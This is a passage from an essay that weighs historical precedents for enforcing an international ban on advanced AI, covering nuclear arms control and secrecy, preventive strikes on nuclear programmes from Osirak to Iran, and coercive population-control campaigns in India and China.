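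The people in charge were also less frightened than the scientists. Stalin, as far as historians can tell, did not greatly fear the bomb or an arms race. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and thought their monopoly gave them influence. So the negotiations failed because the two governments distrusted each other and were not alarmed enough about the bomb, rather than because alarm wrecked the talks.

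The National Security Council's *NSC 68* said that effective control of nuclear weapons would require the Soviet Union to open up enough that its system would start to change. Secrecy was one way Stalin kept power, and he would not allow foreign inspectors into the country. In this case, verification was a greater threat to the dictatorship than to the United States, whereas critics of AI-safety advocacy often expect verification to strengthen authoritarian rule.

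The nuclear case counts against Thiel's prediction. Alarm was very strong, yet serious hope for even this limited form of international government lasted about a year. Rulers would have had to give up power to create it, and they refused.

### Secrecy and the president's bomb

Alarm about the bomb had a larger effect inside the United States. In 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing research on fission so that Germany could not use it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It cites a study by Katja Grace, who found that Szilard's campaign had limited success but probably contributed to later censorship. Alex Wellerstein's 2021 history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*, also begins with these scientists. They wanted to withhold a few papers for a time, and the wartime government turned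 this practice into a system with guards, censors and informers.

After the war most of the scientists wanted less secrecy. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a strong role in atomic energy, and helped to win civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. But while Congress was debating the Act, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and legislators tightened its secrecy rules. Under the Act the government owned all plutonium and enriched uranium, the FBI investigated anyone who needed access to secret data, and anyone who passed on secrets with intent to injure the United States could be executed.

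Congress gave the government these extraordinary peacetime powers partly because of alarm about the bomb, and the pretext claim is right to that extent. But legislators wrote the harshest parts to protect an American monopoly against the Soviet Union, while the people most alarmed by the weapon itself were asking for openness. The secrecy also did not work very well. Soviet spies had already penetrated the wartime project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the American government's published account of how it had made the bomb.

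Officials later used the secrecy system against people who urged restraint. In 1949 Oppenheimer and other government advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether he could still be trusted with secrets. The hearing examined his past association with Communists, about which he had not always told the truth, and his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The FBI had been listening to his conversations, including some with his lawyers. The commissioners voted four to one against him. He was not jailed and kept his job as director of the independent Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but other scientists could see what might happen to them if they gave unwelcome advice. In 2022 the American government annulled the decision and called the process flawed.

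The president's control over nuclear weapons has lasted longer still. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. Wellerstein has argued that such control began as a way to restrain the generals. By the time of the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* (1956), the president could also authorise use in advance, and Eisenhower allowed some commanders to fire in an emergency. Once missiles could cross an ocean in half an hour, the president had little time to consult anyone. An American president can still order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress, a court or the cabinet.

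Garry Wills, in *Bomb Power* (2010), argues that the president's power to launch nuclear weapons changed the whole presidency. Once one person was trusted with the power to end the world, he argues, it seemed petty to deny that person secret operations or undeclared wars. This is hard to prove, because the Cold War would have enlarged the presidency anyway. But the power to launch fails two tests of limited government, since no court can stop an order in time and the power has no fixed scope. Voters can remove the president, but perhaps not soon enough to prevent a launch.

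This concentration of power seems to come from owning nuclear weapons, not from campaigns about their dangers. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and there too the decision to use them belongs to one leader. Japan and Sweden have had strong movements against the bomb but have no nuclear weapons, and their leaders have no comparable power. If the great powers had agreed in 1946 to give up the bomb, no president would have had the power to order a nuclear launch.

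### What protest achieved

Most of the successful limits came later and were more modest. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Over the next few years researchers found radioactive strontium in children's teeth, and more than 9,000 scientists petitioned the United Nations against testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing from late 1958 until 1961. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war in 1962, and the next year the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water.

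Underground tests stayed legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The governments settled for a ban on other tests, which each could check from outside the other's territory with aircraft, air samples and other instruments, so it needed no inspectors or new police powers. Protesters had made governments stop the poisoning that voters could see, but the arms race continued largely unchecked. Countries kept building better weapons and went on to explode more bombs underground than they had in the air.

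By then Soviet leaders, who had the power to sign treaties, had come to fear nuclear war. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, Stalin had used disarmament mainly as propaganda, but Nikita Khrushchev's government told the Chinese Communists in 1963 that "The atomic bomb does not respect the class principle."

The two superpowers also wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between them that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got help with civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that this bargain became possible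 only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries were protected by an American or Soviet guarantee, and others found a bomb too expensive. But the treaty's inspectors have counted nuclear material in dozens of countries for half a century without turning any of them into a police state. They visit plants and keep accounts, and have little to do with ordinary citizens.

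The bargain was unequal, though, and the nuclear powers were slow to keep their side of it. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that fear of the bomb's spread has led the United States into aggressive policies, including threats of preventive war. That criticism is fair, and states have also used force in Iraq and Iran.

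The largest protests came in the 1980s. The American freeze movement asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution. President Reagan said that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement, but the FBI concluded that the Soviet Union did not control it.

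Did the protests move governments? There is evidence on both sides:

- The United States put new missiles into Europe in late 1983 despite huge demonstrations there, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported a freeze. The superpowers never agreed to one.
- Reagan's language softened after 1982, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-based missiles of intermediate range, with inspectors in each other's countries.

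The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit for the change. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf compared several periods and found that American protest helped push governments into negotiations. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how Western scientists influenced Soviet policy through their Soviet colleagues. Others credit Reagan's military build-up, or Gorbachev's need to spend less on arms. There is better support for the claim that protest helped start talks than for the claim that it determined what the governments signed.

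### Would plutonium require a police state?

In the 1970s some critics made a prediction about nuclear power that closely resembles the enforcement claim about AI. Engineers planned to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and use it as new fuel. The American government expected about 1,000 large reactors by 2000, each producing roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the reactors would produce enough for 25,000 bombs a year. A 1 per cent accounting error could hide the loss of enough plutonium for 250 bombs.

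Russell Ayres, writing in a Harvard law journal in 1975, expected the authorities to vet and watch plutonium workers, plant informers among critics of nuclear power, and carry out sweeping searches when material went missing. Robert Jungk warned in his 1977 book *Der Atom-Staat* ("The Nuclear State") that West Germany was already on this path. The political theorist Langdon Winner used Ayres's argument in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" and pointed out that people who come to depend on a dangerous technology may accept the loss of freedoms as a practical necessity.

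Governments took the kinds of measures that the critics had predicted, but did not go as far as the critics expected. West German intelligence officers bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a manager in the nuclear industry, because they suspected him of links with terrorists. They found nothing, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed them in 1977. Britain passed a law in 1976 that allowed its nuclear police to carry guns. France has extracted plutonium on a large scale for decades and moves it around the country under armed guard. But all three countries have remained democracies, and most people there hardly notice the precautions.

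The United States never developed a plutonium economy, so the question was never answered there. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test led President Ford to hold back commercial plutonium extraction in 1976, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely the next year. Reagan lifted the restriction in 1981, but fresh uranium was cheap and the electricity companies had lost interest. By 2000 the country had about 100 reactors, a tenth of the number forecast.

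The case of plutonium complicates the claim about enforcement. Ayres thought that a free market in plutonium would require policing, but Ford and Carter kept plutonium off the market because they feared the spread of bombs. A few companies lost a line of business, but nobody had to monitor thousands of lorry drivers. Restricting a dangerous technology early can require less policing than letting it spread, provided that people can do without it.

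### How far AI resembles the bomb

People who want AI regulated often compare it to nuclear weapons. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, while Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an AI version of the agency that regulates American reactors.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for chips. Few companies can make them, and a large data centre, like an enrichment plant, is hard to build and hard to hide. But CyberScoop calls data and algorithms "essentially impossible to control". A finished AI model also has no nuclear equivalent. Stealing eight kilograms of plutonium leaves the accounts eight kilograms short, whereas a thief can copy a model without removing the original, then make a thousand more copies.

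A larger difference between nuclear energy and AI is their civilian value. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that in the 1940s nobody knew what nuclear energy was worth and only a few places used it, whereas companies all over the world already earn money from AI. Governments could also offer reactors to countries that gave up bombs, because a power station is not a weapon. The same AI model, however, may write software for a bank and attack another country's computers. A ban on superintelligence that leaves today's systems legal would avoid some of this difficulty, but governments would still give up any income or cures that a stronger system might have produced.

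Some campaigners underestimate how much power governments would lose by agreeing to international control. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the failure of the Baruch Plan on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and calls the power they surrender in arms control "largely symbolic". But Stalin would have given up real power under the plan, because he would have had to let foreigners locate his atomic plants while only the United States had atomic bombs.

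The most important difference may be timing. A country that can destroy its enemy even after being attacked gains little from more warheads, which helped the superpowers accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point for AI, where a further advance might always bring a further advantage. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds "no clear example" of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came after both superpowers had built thousands of weapons and been frightened by them. Advocates who think that nobody would survive the first superintelligence need an agreement before anyone has built it, or while only one country is close. Governments last tried to reach an agreement that early in 1946.

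## Have arms limits been enforced by bombing, and did it work?

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that since 1941 countries have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times, mostly during wars that had started for other reasons. Few of these attacks enforced a limit that the target had broken, but they are the closest precedents for a strike on a data centre, because they too aimed to destroy an expensive installation before its owner could use it to build something dangerous.

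### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor, Osirak. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it started operating. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, as Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if his country had stood by, "Another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people."

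Israel claimed self-defence, but Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows research reactors, and had accepted international inspections. Israel had never signed the treaty. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) called the raid a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for it, according to the council's voting record.

The political scientist Dan Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made (*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*). The last column shows how long the reactor would have taken at each rate to produce eight kilograms, the IAEA's figure for one bomb.

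| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| The CIA, in 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |

Israel, which carried out the attack, had the highest estimate. Iraq would also have had to hide plutonium production from French technicians who were at the reactor every day. Making enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods, and Reiter thinks the French would have noticed and cut off the fuel. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that American documents released that year suggest the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained the danger.

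*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), a history based on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

According to Reiter, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him to build a deterrent against Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while its scientists enriched uranium elsewhere.

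Historians disagree about what Saddam intended before the raid. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. If so, the raid accelerated a weapons programme rather than creating one. But Reiter's source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a physicist whom other Iraqi scientists and former weapons inspectors have accused of exaggerating.

Defenders of the raid emphasise that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Bill Clinton later called the attack "a really good thing". Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence Reiter takes most seriously, argues that without the reactor Iraq had to enrich uranium, which proved too difficult. Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the slower route partly supports this. But Tamsett assumes that the reactor could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. Jafar expected to have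 enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraq did not get that far because it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, which nobody could have counted on in 1981.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

During the 1991 war, the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites but missed some because it did not know they were there. After the war, UN inspectors found and dismantled the secret programme. They could do so only because Iraq had been defeated and the Security Council had made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire.

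That condition was an arms limit in the full sense, and the United States twice attacked Iraq to enforce it. In January 1993, after Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American missiles hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah. Fuhrmann judges that the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium. In December 1998, after Iraq obstructed the inspectors again, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. They seem to have hit only one site relevant to nuclear weapons, a plant that housed machine tools. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

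Nobody outside Iraq could therefore be sure what Saddam was doing when the American government began to argue for an invasion in 2002. In September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." President George W. Bush used the same image in a speech on 7 October, and within days Congress authorised him to go to war. American intelligence agencies concluded in an official estimate that month that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. Much of the case rested on aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges but the Energy Department's specialists thought were for rockets.

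Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his staff had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He said that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, and that documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began within the week.

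The United States and Britain claimed that Security Council resolutions from 1990 and 1991 still authorised force. Most international lawyers rejected this, and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, later called the war illegal. The American and allied governments sent more than a thousand specialists, known as the Iraq Survey Group, to find the weapons. The group reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended his nuclear programme in 1991 but wanted to resume work on banned weapons once sanctions ended. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of deaths, has recorded around 200,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion, many of them in later fighting between Iraqis. About 4,500 American troops also died.

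The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best evidence in this history for the pretext claim. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said afterwards that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the main reason for war because it was the one they could all agree on. These officials exploited a fear of nuclear weapons that people had held for half a century. But the people who had spent those years warning about nuclear weapons did not ask for the invasion, and many marched against it.

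The case also shows that verification does not always stop preventive wars. The inspectors were in the country and their findings were correct, but the American government preferred its own intelligence. An AI treaty with excellent inspectors could fail in the same way if a powerful member had already decided what they should find.

### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within a year, perhaps within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Both statements could be true, because Netanyahu was describing what Iran could do and the agencies were describing what its leaders had decided.

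On 22 June the United States joined the war by bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The enrichment plant at Fordow is 80 to 90 metres under a mountain, according to CISAC's *The US Strike on Iran's Nuclear Sites*. The war lasted twelve days. The Iranian government counted 1,060 dead in Iran, a human rights group counted 1,190, and Iran's missiles killed 33 people in Israel. Israel and the United States told the Security Council that they had acted in self-defence. Many lawyers disagreed, because no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent.

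President Trump said the sites had been "completely obliterated". A leaked assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, and later official estimates put it at up to two years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Iran Attack Was Impressive. Airpower Has Its Limits* gives several years as the best case and calls even that uncertain. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the estimates are hard to settle because nobody can reliably assess the damage, or what remains of the uranium, without people on the ground.

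The IAEA inspectors who could have done this lost most of their access. Within days of the ceasefire, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In November 2025 the agency could still inspect some undamaged facilities, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس* ("The Agency").

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, during a round of negotiations, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They hit nuclear sites in this war too. A ceasefire in April collapsed in July. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that by the autumn inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war was definitely over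 and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the inspectors wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked.

Before the first attack, the IAEA knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Since then, nobody outside Iran has been able to verify how much is left or where it is. As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out, this lack of verification is not evidence that Iran has diverted the uranium to weapons. The bombing also prevented the inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had told the IAEA about on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Weiss (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*.

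Defenders of the strikes can point to more than a year of delay at the damaged sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025. But after Osirak, Iraq left its ruined reactor for inspectors to look at and worked somewhere else, so the lack of building work at Natanz is weak evidence of what is happening in the rest of Iran.

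Two other defences of the June 2025 attack have held up less well. CSIS's *Inside Trump's Strike on Iran's Nuclear Program* called the attack probably the right decision, partly on the grounds that Iran backs down when it faces overwhelming force. Iran has not backed down on inspections. Horschig (2025), in *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy*, argued that the attack had not set back diplomacy to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She may be right about the rest of the world, but she wrote four months before the second war, and diplomacy with Iran has gone badly.

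### When do states attack?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) listed every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. They then statistically tested several explanations for what makes such attacks more likely. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them, contrary to what many scholars had assumed.

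A history of violent conflict between the two countries was one of the strongest predictors. Its estimate in the journal version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), is nearly three times the standard error, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers reproduced the estimate from the original data in 2020, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of cases. Fuhrmann adds in his later chapter that every country attacked while it lacked nuclear weapons was undemocratic, though several democracies also worked on a bomb.

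Fear of the consequences evidently stopped some attacks, even if it did not make attacks rarer on average. The chapter describes how Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Indian officials worried about condemnation. President Bush refused to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback".

The main result is worrying for AI. Governments accepted serious consequences when a rival's weapon seemed threatening enough, and a government that believed a rival's AI could kill everyone would have a stronger motive than any in the data. It would be less likely to act on that motive against a country it had never fought, but China and the United States fought each other in Korea.

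### Giving up the bomb without a war

Most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons, and several that tried have stopped. Of these, South Africa went furthest. In 1977, Soviet satellites detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack the country's main enrichment plant, but the United States declined. South Africa went on to build six bombs, then took them apart around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and let inspectors check its records. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the white government had fewer enemies to deter. It may also not have wanted to leave the bombs to its successors. Argentina and Brazil dropped their rival programmes at about the same time and agreed to inspect each other.

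In *Military strikes won't keep Iran from becoming a nuclear state; diplomacy will*, Collins (2025) concludes from research on such cases that strikes tend not to work and that broad, resolute diplomacy does better. The comparison is not quite fair, because governments usually consider bombing only the countries that diplomacy has failed to persuade. North Korea is one of those countries. In 1994 the United States was ready to risk a war over North Korea's reactors but made a deal instead. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

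Iran allows a better comparison because it has experienced both approaches. Under a 2015 agreement it kept its enrichment below 3.67 per cent, and the IAEA certified that it was complying when Trump withdrew in 2018. Iran built its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent after the withdrawal. The agreement had a serious flaw, since its limits would have started to expire within a few years, but inspectors knew where the uranium was while it lasted.

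Libya is harder to classify. It gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, and supporters of the war gave the invasion some of the credit. But Libya had made similar offers before and wanted sanctions lifted. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces, so other rulers have little reason to copy him.

### From reactors to data centres

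Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor that Bush had declined to bomb is probably the one that went best for the attacker. Israel destroyed the reactor in September 2007, before it was running. Syria bulldozed the ruins, did not retaliate and never rebuilt it, and few governments complained. Seven years later the jihadist group Islamic State controlled that part of Syria, and a working reactor there would have been extremely dangerous.

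Syria depended on North Korea for the reactor and had no alternative. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, generalizes this into the hypothesis that strikes may discourage a country that has barely started, have mixed effects on one that is halfway, and speed up one that has mastered the whole technology. If the same is true of AI, bombing would work best against a country that had smuggled in some chips and could not replace them, and worst against the United States or China, which have thousands of capable engineers and, increasingly, their own chip industries.

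Enforcing a ban by bombing also raises a legal problem, because a strike delays a programme most when it comes early, long before an attack is imminent, and that is when it is hardest to justify legally. Israel hurried to bomb the Osirak reactor partly because bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. With AI, the end of training would be a similar deadline, since bombing the data centre after that would not destroy copies of the finished model elsewhere.

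Bombing facilities also leaves the experts alive. Reiter notes that Israeli agents may have murdered an Egyptian and two Iraqi engineers who worked on Iraq's programme. In June 2025, Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists. Governments that used force to enforce an AI ban would also be tempted to kill researchers, because those who know how to build a forbidden system would survive the loss of their chips.

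This history offers little evidence about a confrontation between nuclear powers, because almost every attack on a nuclear programme has fallen on a country that did not yet have the bomb. The one exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's 1991 Scud missile attack on Israel's Dimona reactor, which missed. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's programme, even with tactical nuclear weapons, but the United States never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during a border conflict in 1969, but did not.

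India and Pakistan each considered bombing the other's nuclear plants in the 1980s, but in 1988 they signed an agreement not to do so. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the sites they promise not to attack.

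## What did other campaigns against catastrophe lead to?

Since the 1960s people have also campaigned against overpopulation, climate change, the loss of the ozone layer and terrorism. Some of these campaigns led to mass coercion and others to ordinary regulation. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, use the term "response risk" for the danger that a reaction to a threat does harm, perhaps more than the threat itself would. They think existential risks are especially prone to this because such risks are so large and often speculative. One form is the "stomp reflex", in which leaders abuse emergency powers to strengthen the people at the top and shield them from scrutiny.

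| | Population | Climate | Ozone | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people feared | Famines that would kill hundreds of millions | Heat, floods and failed harvests | Skin cancer and crop damage | More attacks like those of 11 September 2001 |
| What campaigners wanted | Contraception, and in some cases compulsory limits on births | Lower emissions, and in a few cases authoritarian rule | An end to certain chemicals | Wider powers for police and spies, which officials themselves requested |
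| What governments did | Voluntary programmes in many countries, forced sterilisation in India, birth limits in China | Targets, taxes and subsidies | A worldwide phase-out | Secret mass collection of phone and internet data |
| Whom they coerced | Poor Indians, and Chinese women above all | Mainly companies, and some protesters | Manufacturers and smugglers | Detained immigrants, while surveillance reached almost everyone |
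| How it ended | Indian voters stopped it in 1977, while China's one-child limit lasted until 2016 | It continues | The ozone layer is recovering | Congress reversed part of it after 2013 |

### Mass sterilisation in India

The best-known warning about population was the biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes his view that Americans should limit births "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". When an Indian minister suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead, and should have sent doctors, helicopters and surgical instruments. He wrote that this was perhaps coercion, "but coercion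 in a good cause".

In his last chapter, Ehrlich considered what would happen if he was wrong. He used a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is safe because a believer loses nothing if there is no God. If no famine came, Ehrlich wrote, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. But such a wager is safe only if the precaution does no harm, and he left out the men whom doctors would sterilise against their will.

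Paul Ehrlich's prediction of famine was wrong. According to Reason, the world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and the share of people in developing countries who were undernourished fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* credits better seeds, irrigation and fertiliser, which let Indian farmers grow three times as much wheat on the same land.

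A column in the Los Angeles Times, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), blames Ehrlich for inspiring the modern population control movement. It cites the journalist Charles Mann, who wrote that health workers' pay in Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and elsewhere depended on the number of contraceptive devices they inserted. But the movement was already powerful when Ehrlich joined it. Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) traces its worldwide history, and *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, by the historian Gyan Prakash, uses Connelly's research to explain what happened in India.

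India made population control part of its first five-year plan in the early 1950s. By the mid-1960s the Ford Foundation, an American charity, had its largest foreign office there and was paying for much of the programme. President Lyndon Johnson raised population when he discussed food aid with India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. From 1966 the central government gave the states 30 rupees for every vasectomy, to divide between patients, staff and recruiters. In famine-stricken Bihar, the number of people who accepted sterilisation or a contraceptive device rose from 100,000 to 200,000 in a year. The historian Marika Vicziany, whom Prakash cites, considers such offers coercive in themselves, because destitute people could hardly refuse. A 1970 Ford Foundation report suggested that compulsory sterilisation might be justified. India held large vasectomy camps from 1971, and the number of men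 sterilised annually rose from 1.3 million to 3.1 million by 1972–73.

On 25 June 1975 India declared a state of emergency at Gandhi's request. A court had found her guilty of electoral malpractice, and the opposition wanted her to resign. Concern about population growth played no part in the decision. According to India's Press Information Bureau, the government detained nearly 35,000 people without trial and censored all newspapers. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not ask judges to free them. Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his causes.

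The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025) describes men hiding in fields and wells when officials came. One worker told the anthropologist Emma Tarlo that he would have lost his job if he had refused a vasectomy. Police shot people who resisted. Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation* reports more than a dozen dead in Old Delhi and more than 50 in the northern city of Muzaffarnagar.

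The next government appointed a retired chief justice, J. C. Shah, to investigate. His commission's figures, which India's Ministry of Home Affairs reproduced in *Data on Sterilization* (2025), show that many states far exceeded their sterilization targets for 1976–77.

| | Target | Sterilisations | Sterilisations ÷ target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 1.9 |
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 |
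| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 | 2.1 |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 |

Including the 2.6 million operations the year before, the total was about 10.8 million. The commission heard of 1,774 deaths, roughly one for every 6,000 operations, and of 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. The figures do not separate forced operations from voluntary ones.

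Comparing sterilisations before and during the Emergency gives a rough estimate of what it added. In 1972–73, while courts and elections still worked, the programme used payments, targets and camps to sterilise 3.1 million men. The peak under the Emergency was 2.6 times as high, or slightly less if the women sterilised in 1972–73 are included. Alarm about population, backed by foreign money, had led to the programme and its targets. The Emergency then removed the judges, journalists and opponents who could have restrained the programme.

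Foreign alarm about India's population also helped to excuse the result. *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024), an article in the Hindu nationalist weekly *Organiser*, quotes former World Bank president Robert McNamara as saying, "At long last, India is moving to effectively address its population problem." Gandhi's own government had a less apocalyptic motive. Rebecca Williams, in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, concludes from the commission's archive that officials saw family planning mainly as a technical cure for poverty.

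Gandhi called an election in early 1977 and lost it badly, especially in the north, where officials had sterilised the most people by force. The number of sterilisations fell below a million the following year. Ravi Gulhati judged in *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank staff paper, that coercion had set family planning back.

### China's one-child policy

China had no election that could stop its birth-control programme. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that coercion began soon after 1970, while Mao Zedong was still in power. Local workers recorded women's contraceptive use and menstrual cycles, and harassed those with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to abortions. They also threatened to leave extra children unregistered, which would deny them rations and schooling. The average number of children per woman fell from almost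 six to about 2.75 by the end of the decade.

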